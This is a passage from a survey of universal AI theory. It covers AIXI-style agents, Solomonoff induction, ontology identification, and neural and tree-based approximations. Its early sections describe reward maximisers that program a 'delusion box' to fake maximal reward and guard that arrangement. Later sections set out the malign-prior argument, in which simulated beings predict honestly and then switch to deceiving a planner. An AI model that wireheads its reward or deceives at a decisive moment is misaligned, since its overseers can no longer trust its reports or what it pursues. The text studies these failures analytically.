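*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what various ideal agents would do with a "delusion box", a programmable device between the world and the agent's sensors. Each action consists of a part that acts on the world and a short program for the box, which transforms the world's output before it reaches the agent. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. An agent that maximises reward can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum.

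Let P be the agent's probability that it has such a box, and r the average reward it expects to earn without using it. Using the box earns at least P per step on average. Leaving it alone earns r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when:

P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is about 0.67 if honest work earns 0.5 per step and 0.91 if it earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be sufficiently certain of the box.

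Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't help if the goal is still about observations. Suppose a goal's value halves with each step of delay. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal in the world, but the box can display the signs of success in three, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^-7, which is less than 1%. An agent that earns utility by predicting its observations correctly programs the box to show something easy to predict. Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau consider, only the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the box all the time, because the box hides the part of the world it hasn't learned about yet.

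Ring and Orseau call these results arguments, not theorems, but better prediction seems unlikely to prevent the failure, because a more accurate model would only make the agent more certain of what the box does. The reward-maximising agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of each percept intact, so it can still observe the world and use its knowledge to protect the arrangement. In a simplified version where the environment can also overwrite the agent's program, Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its program unchanged.

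### Goals over inferred states

People can care about things they aren't observing. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear but believes are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be well, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him false beliefs about them. He proposes that an agent first infer a model of the world from its history, then calculate utility from the states of that model. Covering the agent's camera changes what the agent will see, but the model doesn't predict that it will make the dogs any happier.

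Hibbard's first example is a world with three bits. At each step, the second bit takes the first bit's old value and the third takes the second's. The first becomes 1 if the old second and third bits differ and 0 if they are the same, except that this result is flipped 1% of the time. The agent sees only the first and third bits, and can overwrite both observations with any values. Its goal is to name "the variable that is not observed".

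During a training period, the agent finds that the two visible bits usually go through a cycle of seven steps. Two bits have only four possible states, too few to track a seven-step cycle, so the shortest model that fits has a third, hidden bit. The agent's goal then applies to that bit. While the agent observes the visible bits, it can always name the hidden bit's value, which equals the first bit's value one step earlier. If it overwrote its observations, it would have to work from memory, and the random flips would reduce its accuracy to about 96% after seven unseen steps, 72% after seventy and 51% after 350. The agent therefore leaves its sensors alone.

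Without the random flips, memory would work as well as observation, and Hibbard concedes that the agent would then have no reason to keep observing. He offers examples but no general proof. The harder problem is that the phrase "the variable that is not observed" has to match exactly one thing in a model the agent hasn't yet learned when the designer writes the phrase. For a real agent, the phrase might be "John Smith is healthy". Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that will match, but accepts that this can't work in arbitrary environments. The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an agent whose model treats a pistol as a hair dryer may shoot itself, though such a model would be dangerous whatever the goal.

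### Making diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses this matching problem using a goal that seems easy to define, making diamonds. An ontology here is the set of kinds of things a model contains. Diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. Arbital distinguishes two difficulties. The designers may not know what the world is ultimately made of, and so may not know what a carbon atom really is. Even if they know exactly what diamond is, they may be unable to find it in the agent's model.

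To see the first difficulty, suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The agent's models list atoms and their bonds, and its utility is the number of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Experiments then favour a model that contains only protons, neutrons and electrons. This model has no items labelled "carbon", so the utility function returns 0 however many diamonds there are.

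The agent keeps acting. Suppose it still gives a probability of one in a million to a strange hypothesis that fits the old format: the world consists of indivisible atoms, and some of them form a giant computer that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the agent's sensors. The agent can make a thousand diamond atoms in its laboratory, or send a message that has a 1% chance of getting the computer's operators to make one diamond atom.

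| | Count in the nuclear model (99.9999%) | Count in the strange atomic model (0.0001%) | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make diamond in the laboratory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send the message | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00000001 |

The function gives the laboratory's diamond no value in either model. It can't identify the diamond in the nuclear model, and in the atomic model the diamond exists only in a simulation. The agent therefore sends the message. Allowing only atomic models wouldn't change this, because the strange hypothesis would then be the only one that fits the experiments.

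An obvious repair is to redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. This definition includes carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. It forms the same bonds but slowly decays into nitrogen. The atomic model couldn't represent this difference, so the original goal doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

### Translating a goal automatically

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, looks for a procedure that would translate a goal from an old model to a new one. His models have a finite list of hidden states. The procedure searches for two tables of probabilities, one that translates new states into old ones and one that translates back. With a good pair of tables, each model can stand in for the other. For example, if the agent translates a new state into the old model, works out the result of an action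 there and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and has to stand in the rightmost one. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It divided the new middle cell almost equally between the old second and third. The goal "stand at the right end" therefore carries over to the right end of the new corridor, as expected.

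If the goal had been "stand in the third cell", the same table would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the new third cell about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is correct if the designer meant "one step from the right end", but not if she meant "two steps from the left end". Both descriptions picked out the same cell in the old corridor, and neither model contains information the procedure could use to decide which one she meant.

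de Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It needs too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes the paper as a preliminary attempt and says a great deal of work remains on which results survive a change of model. Universal mixtures add a further difficulty, because their hypotheses are arbitrary programs. Nobody wrote these programs to be read, and one that predicts perfectly may store the world in a compressed form with no separate part for each object. The designer would need to find diamonds in every program with significant weight.

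Someone could instead train a second system to translate the model's internal states into human concepts. In the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one reader points out that people learn each other's concepts from few examples, but warns that favouring simple translators could exclude the correct one, which may have to be complicated because the model it translates is so large. A simplicity preference that helps with prediction could therefore make translation harder.

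Even perfect translation would leave some facts about the world that no evidence can settle. Suppose a sealed vault contains diamonds under one hypothesis and glass under another, and nobody will ever open it. Both hypotheses predict the same percepts whatever the agent does. AIXI can ignore the difference because no reward depends on it. For an agent that wants diamonds, the contents may be the most important fact about the vault, but the agent's belief about them depends entirely on the prior. Learning about the world and specifying a goal are therefore different tasks. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, lists realistic world-models and value specification under separate headings.

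### Goals over whole histories

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI without using the internal structure of its hypotheses. The generalised agent can maximise any continuous utility function of its whole history of actions and percepts. Continuity roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference to the utility. Without it, there may be no best policy. For example, if acting for the first time at step t earns 1 − 1/t, it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing.

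Hibbard's proposal fits this form, at least where the resulting function is continuous. An agent's history determines how probable it considers each hidden state, so the expected number of diamonds is a function of the history. But the framework doesn't help anyone write that function. It also allows "the number of diamonds the camera has shown", and an agent with that goal would use the delusion box.

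General utilities also require an interpretation of the probability lost when a program in Levin's class stops printing. It could be the chance that the agent dies at that point, or it could reflect the agent's ignorance of what follows, because the hypothesis makes no further predictions. For the second interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter study a rule that assumes the worst possible continuation.

The choice can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but half of the remaining probability disappears each time the agent takes it, so the first reward counts for half its amount, the second for a quarter, and so on.

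| How the agent treats the lost probability | Value of always playing safe | Value of always taking the risk |
|---|---|---|
| As death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| As ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |

The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step, and the risky action looks better. If the lowest reward were 0, as it usually is for AIXI, the worst continuation would give no reward and the two interpretations would agree. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that lost probability generally corresponds to a chance of death. They also concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

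### Hypotheses with inhabitants

A program can also predict the data well by simulating beings who want to predict that data. In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that such beings could gain control over important predictions made with the universal prior. Mark Xu developed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

Xu first points out that the shortest program can be a roundabout one. He imagines a programming language in which the user has to type every character ten times, except in quoted text. The shortest way to write nearly any long program in this language is to put it in quoted text and add a brief command, with each character typed ten times, that passes the text to an ordinary interpreter. Similarly, the shortest program for our data might first simulate a different universe.

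Suppose the task is to predict what a person will type. A program could simulate the person and the room, or the whole Earth. It could also simulate our universe from the beginning and then pick out the person, which may take fewer bits to specify, because the early universe was simpler than the Earth is now. Or it could simulate another, simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. That would take an enormous amount of computing, but the universal prior doesn't penalise running time.

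Xu's example of a simple universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Programmers have written its rules in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language, and Xu estimates that the shortest version contains about 4 bytes of information. He guesses that 8 more bytes could describe a starting pattern from which intelligent life develops, and that another 2 could specify an output rule, such as reading one cell at regular intervals. He rounds the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

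The inhabitants might discover that their physics is simple. They could then infer that their universe is a hypothesis in the universal priors that others use, and that they could control what it predicts by controlling the cells that simple output rules pick out. If they care about what happens in other universes, they have a reason to control those cells. Xu's example of a prediction worth controlling is one that decides which program people will write and run next.

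### Why their program might be short

The inhabitants have to choose whose data to output. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes how they might choose. They would sample civilisations, find the data to which those civilisations apply Solomonoff induction, and favour cases where the prior gives the inhabitants' own universe more weight and where the inhabitants would gain more by corrupting the prediction.

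An example with invented numbers shows why this could make their program shorter than a direct simulation of our universe. Suppose our universe contains 2^100 places and times where a stream of data might begin. A direct program needs about 100 bits to pick out ours. Suppose only 2^60 of these streams inform important decisions, and the inhabitants put each of them on a different readable cell. Picking out the right cell then takes about 60 bits. The inhabitants' program saves 40 bits, so it is shorter if describing their universe and its output rule takes fewer than 40 bits. Both programs also need bits to account for our physical laws. The direct program has to state them, and the inhabitants' program needs more bits to pick out a cell because the inhabitants have to divide their cells among universes with different laws.

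Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a machine that suits a given group of inhabitants, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the other universes and decisions would save the inhabitants 30 to 40 bits. This is well below the 128 bits for their universe, so these figures alone don't make their program the shorter one. Xu also estimates that it takes about a million bytes to specify that someone is using this prior, on this machine, for an important decision, and he considers the 16 bytes (128 bits) small by comparison. But that total favours the inhabitants only to the extent that they can work out bits that a direct program has to include.

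### Honest until the decisive prediction

If the inhabitants made false predictions from the start, their hypothesis would soon lose its weight. They would therefore predict as accurately as they could until a decision came up that mattered enough to them. Xu argues that switching to false predictions at that point adds nothing to the program's length, because the program contains only their universe and the switch results from their own reasoning. By contrast, "alternate for six bits, then all ones" was penalised with seven extra bits because its program had to include an instruction to switch.

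The bound on total error doesn't rule this out, because it limits only the sum of the errors. Suppose a direct program and an inhabited one have predicted everything equally well so far, but on the decisive bit the direct program predicts the truth with certainty and the inhabited one predicts the opposite.

| Length of the inhabited program | Probability the mixture gives to the truth | Log loss on this bit |
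|---|---|---|
| 10 bits shorter than the direct program | 0.1% | 10 bits |
| The same | 50% | 1 bit |
| 10 bits longer | 99.9% | 0.001 bits |

Even the worst row is well within the bound for a direct program of 1,000 bits. The inhabited hypothesis loses all its weight after this one bit, but the planner may have acted by then. About a thousand inhabited programs, each 10 bits longer than the direct program, would together have nearly its weight, and could do similar damage if they all made the same false prediction.

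When the predictions guide a planner, the inhabitants might not need to give up any weight. They could predict disaster if the planner presses the right-hand button, while still correctly predicting what happens when it presses the left-hand one. If the planner believed the threat, it would never test it, as with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, although here nobody has built the threat into the machine.

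### Doubts about the inhabitants' influence

The argument depends on quantities nobody has measured. Life might need a far longer description than Xu's 8 bytes, or the direct program might be shorter than he assumes. When critics and defenders exchanged guesses online, their estimates for just one step, finding an output rule the inhabitants could control, ranged from 18 to 150 bits. Each bit changes the weight by a factor of two, so this range includes both negligible influence and almost complete control. Nobody knows what such inhabitants would want, either.

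One objection is that the simplest output rules start reading at the first moment, long before anyone is alive to control the cell. Xu answers that direct programs also have to start reading at the right time, and that a late start time can have a short description, as some very large numbers do. Another objection is that other simple rules might read a cell faster than physics allows anyone to change it, even if the inhabitants calculate the data first and broadcast them later. The inhabitants would then have to use a more complicated rule, which would reduce their weight.

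The inhabitants would also need a lot of computing power to influence the prior's predictions, because they would have to simulate other universes in enough detail to know who uses the prior and for what. They might prefer to use that computing power for something else. One side of the discussion in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* holds that the argument works only if controlling the prior's predictions takes less computing power than using the prior does. A reader replies that such differences are common, because there are nearly always faster and slower ways to solve the same problem. But a shortcut that works for most problems might not predict the particular bits that a planner is about to receive.

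Different groups of inhabitants might want opposite things and cancel each other out. Xu doubts this because weight falls so quickly with length that one group may dominate any given decision. He also suggests that a hundred equally strong groups could each exert influence with a probability of 1%, each getting a hundredth of the benefit on average. Designers could make the inhabitants' task harder by choosing the universal machine according to precise historical details that take a lot of computation to simulate. Inhabitants who couldn't predict the machine would lose the part of their advantage that comes from targeting machines that suit them, which is 20 to 30 bits on Xu's figures.

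Another defence is to penalise slow programs. Under Schmidhuber's speed prior, if the inhabitants' program took 2^100 times as long as a direct one, it would lose 100 bits of weight relative to the direct program, which is more than it saved in the example above. Simulating our whole universe is very slow too, so a speed prior would favour quick approximations over both that simulation and the inhabitants' program. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* raises two doubts about this defence. The first is that some simple universe might produce inhabitants unusually quickly. The second is Evan Hubinger's argument that even a fast program may search for and then run a smaller program that is not as fast as possible, which leaves some computing time for other purposes.

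Xu concedes that the issue may not matter in the real world, since the universal prior is hard to compute. He adds that Christiano makes roughly the same argument about the prior implicit in neural networks. That claim needs its own evidence, because a network of limited size can't simulate a universe for billions of years.

### An argument about simulation

The argument may be more about simulation in general than about the universal prior. Anyone who considers simple worlds more probable can worry that a simple world contains a simulation of them. If inhabited programs really had most of the weight, an agent that believed its prior would conclude that its data probably came from such inhabitants, and it would be right to expect the switch. On this view the prior is not wrong, and the disagreement is about how likely the agent is to be in a simulation. Unlike the general worry, though, the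 universal prior is something designers choose, and they could choose another.

How an agent should respond to the possibility that it is in a simulation depends on whether its goals concern percepts or the world. AIXI values a reward from a simulator as much as any other, so if it believed it was in a simulation, it would do whatever the simulators rewarded. An agent that cares about the world outside any simulation could act as if it were not in one, because its actions inside a simulation would make little difference to its goal. To do that, it would have to work out which of its hypotheses describe a simulation. The diamond-maker's utility function made this distinction incorrectly, so the agent ignored the diamonds in its own laboratory and sent a message to the operators of an imaginary computer.

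## How well computable approximations predict

A predictor on a real computer can't simulate whole universes, and it must leave out most of the programs that give Solomonoff induction its guarantees. Some researchers therefore choose a smaller class of hypotheses and calculate the mixture over it exactly. Others train neural networks and check whether the networks learn to predict as a mixture over programs would.

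### An exact mixture over prediction trees

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) built the first practical version of AIXI in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. Their agent, Monte Carlo AIXI, replaces programs with prediction trees, which predict the next bit from the last few. For example, one small tree predicts a 1 with probability 0.1 if the last bit was 1, 0.3 if the last two bits were 10, and 0.5 if they were 00. The agent learns these probabilities by counting. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed a case so far, the tree predicts a 1 with probability (b + ½)/(a + b + 1), which is close to Laplace's rule.

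A tree's prior weight depends on its size. The weight is 2^-n, where n is the number of digits in the tree's code. The code has a 1 for each branching point and a 0 for each endpoint, except that endpoints at the maximum depth need no digit. If the maximum depth is three, the small tree's code is 10100, so its weight is 2^-5. The weights of all the trees add up to 1.

With a maximum depth of 5 there are 458,330 trees, and with a depth of 6 there are more than 200 billion. Monte Carlo AIXI used depths of up to 96, but it could calculate the mixture exactly with a method called context tree weighting, which relies on the trees sharing their parts. At each possible branching point, the method averages two probabilities for the data that reach it, one for trees that end there and one for trees that branch. Each new bit changes these averages only along a single path, so a depth of 96 requires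 97 updates per bit.

With a maximum depth of 1, there are only two trees, one that ignores the past and one that uses the last bit, each with weight ½. After 010101, the tree that uses the last bit has assigned the data ten times as much probability as the other tree, and the mixture gives a probability of 0.80 that the next bit is 0.

Actions enter the history as inputs but don't change any counts, so the agent doesn't treat its own choices as evidence. To plan, it samples possible futures instead of examining them all. In each simulation, the agent draws percepts from the mixture and favours actions that did well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried. Once a simulation goes past the futures explored so far, the agent picks actions at random up to the horizon, then uses the total reward to update its estimate for each action along the way. As the number of simulations grows,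 the estimates converge to those of expectimax.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small tasks. For four of them, the best possible score is known or easy to limit:

| Task | Average reward per step | Best possible | Steps of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a corner of a 4 × 4 grid without seeing one's position | 0.24 | 0.24 | 25,000 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10,000 |
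| Kuhn poker, which uses three cards | 0.06 | 0.056 | 5 million |
| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 0.60 | at most 0.67 | 500,000 |

The paper gives the optimum for poker, and the other optima follow from the rules. For example, the rock-paper-scissors opponent always repeats rock after winning with it. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock and then play paper, which gains an average of one point every four rounds.

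Tree search made a large difference in only one of the eight tasks. In that task, the agent has to listen for a tiger while sitting, stand up, and then open a door. It averaged a reward of 3.97 per step with tree search and -0.97 with a simpler method that compared first actions and played at random afterwards. In the other tasks, the simpler method did as well or nearly as well. Veness and colleagues think this is because an accurate model mattered more in those tasks than planning several steps ahead.

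### Why the trees did not scale

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. After up to 250,000 steps it avoided walls, looked for food and ran away from ghosts, but it hadn't learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

Veness and colleagues didn't expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. In the robot's webcam example, 96 bits of memory cover only three pixels. A longer memory would not be enough, because a rule with a short program can need a very large tree. For example, if each bit is 1 exactly when the previous twenty bits contain an odd number of ones, a short program can state the rule, but a tree needs a separate endpoint for each of about a million cases and takes about two million bits to encode. The agent would have to see each case before it could predict what follows it.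 Context tree weighting mostly covers the short-memory laws that Carnap was willing to consider.

The agent also lost much of AIXI's ability to decide when to experiment, because it could see value in an experiment only if it raised reward within the 2 to 12 steps that the agent searched ahead. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act at random in some steps while learning, starting with at least 90% of them. This share fell over time, at a different rate in each task. In some tasks the agent learned its model mostly from random actions, which made up about 95% of the steps in rock-paper-scissors and 79% in noughts and crosses over the experience listed in the table. They made up only a third of the steps in the grid and 0.2% in poker.

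### Training networks on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to avoid the restriction to trees by training networks to predict the outputs of random programs, symbol by symbol. A network with the lowest possible average log loss on these outputs would predict exactly as the Bayesian mixture over the programs does. It wouldn't have to store the programs or calculate their posterior weights, because it would have learned the resulting predictions during training. Researchers call this amortizing the calculation.

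The programs were in a small language with seven instructions. Each ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. The networks trained on about 64 million sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared five architectures in three sizes each, including transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. They also trained networks on two simpler kinds of data:

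- **Random prediction trees.** Context tree weighting is the optimal predictor here, so there is an exact standard. The largest transformer matched it and the largest LSTM came close, while simple recurrent networks did worst.
- **Fifteen algorithmic tasks**, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The largest transformer did best by a clear margin.
- **Random programs.** Larger networks did better, and all networks found the outputs of longer programs harder to predict.

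The match with context tree weighting is strong evidence that a network can learn to imitate a Bayesian mixture. The evidence from random programs is weaker because nobody can calculate the ideal predictions. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead compared the networks with an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss, calculated from a shortened version of the program that produced each output. Every network beat this limit, but the researchers describe the limit as loose, so the ideal predictor could still be far better than the networks.

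Networks trained only on random programs also did better than chance on other tasks. Transformers gained a little accuracy on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs transferred best to the tree data. But when the test sequences were 1,024 symbols long, four times the training length, the transformers failed on the trees and the algorithmic tasks, while LSTMs did best on the trees. A short program for reversing strings works at any length, and limiting it to 256 symbols would take extra instructions. The training data had no sequences longer than 256 symbols, so what a network does on longer ones depends on its own bias, which for transformers of this size differs from a preference for short programs.

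The convergence argument assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds it, assumptions Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic. *From AGI to ASI* bases its claim that trained networks approximate universal prediction partly on a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026). The follow-up treats training on log loss as learning to compress data by amortizing Bayesian prediction, but it leaves open what happens when the network is only close to the optimum.

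### How an almost perfect predictor can fail

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected total log loss is at most η bits above the mixture's on data drawn from the mixture. Averaged over environments by prior weight, the approximation adds at most about 0.7η to the total squared error. In a single environment of weight w, however, it can add an amount proportional to η/w.

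The proof constructs such a failure. Suppose η is 0.001 bits, so the network is almost perfect by the usual measure. After an opening to which the mixture gives a probability of one in a million, the network could predict each of the next thousand bits at 50/50. This would raise its expected loss by at most a millionth of 1,000 bits, or 0.001 bits. In an environment that always produces this opening, the network would make all thousand of these 50/50 predictions, even where the mixture would be almost certain. If the opening had a probability of one in a billion, the network could make a million of them.

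Each extra bit in the true program's length adds a fixed amount to the error bound for exact Solomonoff induction, but for an approximation it can double the part of the error that comes from approximating. Li and Teng developed their proofs with AI tools and checked them afterwards, but readers can check this construction by hand.

This is a serious problem for a planner, because an untried plan may lead to a history that was very rare in training, and a low average loss doesn't limit the errors there. Li and Teng propose including more of the rare but important cases in the training data. If a family of such environments makes up 1% of the training data, approximation can add only on the order of 100η to the average error on that family, however rare the family is elsewhere. But the designer has to know beforehand which families will matter.

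The choice of universal machine also matters more for an approximation than for the exact prior. If two machines can translate each other's programs with 10 extra bits, their exact universal priors differ in total log loss by at most about 10 bits. But if a network is trained with one machine's prior and tested with the other's, Li and Teng's bound allows its approximation error to grow by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. This is an upper limit, and typical errors may be much smaller.

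### Simplicity before training

Networks may favour simple functions even before they see any data. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Chris Mingard and colleagues, preprint 2023, published 2025) examines this for networks that compute Boolean functions, which map yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. Drawing a network's weights at random gives a random function, so the random draw defines a prior over functions. The paper reports that this prior roughly follows 2^-K when K is estimated with a compression algorithm.

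A single artificial neuron gives a rough idea of how this happens. Suppose it multiplies each of two inputs by a random weight, adds a third random number, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. All three numbers come from the same bell curve centred on zero. There are 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, so a prior without any bias would give each a probability of 0.063. The neuron gives these probabilities instead:

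| Function | If "no" is -1 and "yes" is 1 | If "no" is 0 and "yes" is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.108 | 0.277 |
| Copy the first input | 0.108 | 0.048 |
| 1 only if both inputs are "yes" | 0.044 | 0.015 |
| 1 only if exactly one input is "yes" | 0 | 0 |

With either coding, the constant function is more probable than it would be without bias, and the last function is impossible for a single neuron. But the coding changes how strong the preferences are, and can create a new one. Copying an input is as probable as the constant function with the first coding, but less than a fifth as probable with the second. A network's preference for simple functions therefore depends on design choices, much as program length depends on the machine.

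Boolean functions are also an easy case, because a function with a fixed number of inputs is a finite table, whereas Solomonoff's prior covers programs that may run forever. A preference for certain functions before training doesn't determine which function training will find.

The estimate of K is a further weakness. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that ordinary compression algorithms are a poor test because they detect statistical repetition and can miss other kinds of simplicity. For example, a short program can print a million binary digits of pi, but a standard compressor can't shorten them noticeably. A match between a network's prior and a compression-based estimate of K may therefore show only that both favour repetitive patterns.

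### What the claim about language models proves

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior and that its predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. Their proof treats the model as a decompressor. Arithmetic coding can use the model's predictions to store a text in about as many bits as the model's total log loss on it. Adding a random seed and the number of decoding steps gives a program that prints the text and then continues it.

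Wan and Mei add up the weights of these programs to get a computable prior, M̄. These are only some of the programs that print the text, so M̄ never exceeds Solomonoff's M. Training lowers the log loss, which shortens the programs and raises M̄ towards M. They then calculate M̄'s prediction for the next word and find that it is approximately the same as the language model's.

The proof doesn't bound how far M̄ remains below M. It builds M̄ from the model, derives the model's predictions from M̄, and then assumes that M̄ and M make similar predictions. The same argument would work for Laplace's rule, which can also be used for arithmetic coding but never learns that 0101… alternates. The proof therefore adds little to Sterkenburg's observation that every computable predictor approximates some universal one.

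The construction also builds the trained weights into the universal machine, like the built-in photograph, so they add nothing to the length of any program. If a model has seven billion weights of 16 bits each, an ordinary machine needs up to 112 billion bits to describe them. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) finds that large pretrained models compress data well, but less well than standard compression algorithms when the compressed size includes the model.

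This comparison depends on the amount of data. The model's size counts only once, so a large model could make up for its size given enough data. Neural networks also do well in compression contests. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the leading entry for the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, uses an ensemble of them. This is good evidence that networks find a great deal of structure in text, but it doesn't show that they weight explanations by program length.

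Wan and Mei also use their theory to derive a method for choosing the examples in a prompt. They pick examples where the model has little confidence in the right answer, and they report better text classification than with high-confidence examples. This result supports the method more than the theory, because someone unfamiliar with Solomonoff induction might also expect a model to learn more from examples it finds difficult.

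### The link to singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, offers another measure of simplicity. It studies Bayesian learning in models where many different parameter settings give the same predictions, as they do in neural networks. Such a model's mixture averages over all its parameter settings. After n independent observations, the mixture's total log loss is about:

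nL + λ log n

L is the average loss of the best parameter setting, and λ is the learning coefficient. Some models also have a smaller term in log log n. In ordinary models, λ is half the number of parameters. For example, a coin with an unknown bias has one parameter, so learning the bias from 1,000 tosses adds about ½ × log₂ 1000, or 5 bits, to the total loss. In singular models, λ can be smaller. If two parameters affect the predictions only through their product, and the true product is zero, λ is ½ instead of 1.

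Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect this measure to program length. For each model that meets their conditions, they construct one program that first chooses a region of the parameter space at random, then prints simulated data from the region's centre. As it prints more data, it narrows the region. The probability that it prints any given data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability that the model's mixture gives them. The program is one of the hypotheses in the universal prior, so by dominance:

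-log M(data) ≤ nL + λ log n + a constant

As before, this omits the log log n term. The constant includes the length of the model's description. The proof assumes that the parameters lie in a bounded region, that a computer can calculate the relevant probabilities, and that the model gives every outcome at least some fixed positive probability. The formula with λ also requires independent observations from a fixed source.

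Troiani and Murfet's result is an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff induction, so it doesn't show that a network approximates Solomonoff induction. Suppose the model is a coin with an unknown bias and the data are a million alternating bits. The model's mixture over biases has a loss of about a million bits, while the loss of the universal prior M is only about the length of a short program that generates alternating bits. The bound still holds, although the two losses differ by almost a million bits. The theorem also concerns exact Bayesian averaging over parameters, whereas developers train networks by adjusting one set of parameters step by step.

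### One shared bias or many

These results are consistent with two explanations of why neural networks predict well. One is that all good predictors are biased toward short programs and improve as they get closer to the ideal. The other is that each architecture has its own biases, and developers have kept the architectures whose biases suit text, images and other common data.

The best evidence for a shared bias is transfer. Networks trained on random programs improved at other tasks, and Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues say large foundation models can transfer to kinds of data they weren't trained on. But the small transformers that Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained generally transferred poorly. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' tests, architectures trained on the same data differed widely, and transformers failed on longer sequences that followed the same rules. For networks of that size,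 the second explanation fits better. The two explanations might converge in larger networks, but good average performance can't show this, because both explanations predict good average performance.

A better experiment would change the data in a way that hardly affects program length. Researchers could rearrange the pixels in every frame of a large video collection by one fixed rule, such as multiplying each pixel's position number by a constant and wrapping round at the end of the frame. If the rule takes 500 bits to state, adding about 500 bits to any program for the original video gives a program for the rearranged one. Solomonoff induction's total log loss would therefore rise by at most about 500 bits, out of billions.

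The researchers would then train the same network from scratch on each version and add up its log loss from the first prediction onwards. If the network succeeds because it favours short programs, the two totals should be nearly equal. If it succeeds because of other inductive biases that happen to suit ordinary video, rearranging the pixels should raise its total by far more than 500 bits, and different rearrangements should harm different architectures.

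A small network might also fail because it lacks the capacity to undo the rearrangement, so the researchers would have to repeat the test with larger networks and more training. A gap that shrank towards 500 bits would support the shared bias, while one that stayed large would mean the network's success depends on how people happen to arrange their data.

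## How well planning works with a learned model

Researchers usually measure a predictor's average loss on data that somebody else chose. A planner selects which predictions the model makes, and most of them are about actions it will never take. Monte Carlo AIXI planned with prediction trees on small tasks. Newer systems plan in video games and on real robots, using neural network models that are only partly right. Most of the harm to planning comes from errors that grow as the model predicts further ahead and errors that make a bad plan look like the best one.

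### Errors that grow with every step

To look several steps ahead, a planner feeds the model its own predictions. The model predicts the result of the first action, then treats that prediction as an observation and predicts the result of the second. Any error in the first prediction becomes part of the input to the second.

How fast the total error grows depends on the task. Suppose each step adds 1 mm of new error to the model's prediction of an object's position and multiplies the existing error by g. After n steps, the error is 1 + g + g² + … + g^(n−1) mm.

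| Existing error at each step | Example | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 20% (g = 0.8) | A peg sliding down a funnel | 4.5 mm | 5 mm |
| Stays the same (g = 1) | A hand moving over an empty table | 10 mm | 50 mm |
| Grows by 10% (g = 1.1) | A ball rolling over uneven ground | 16 mm | 1.2 m |

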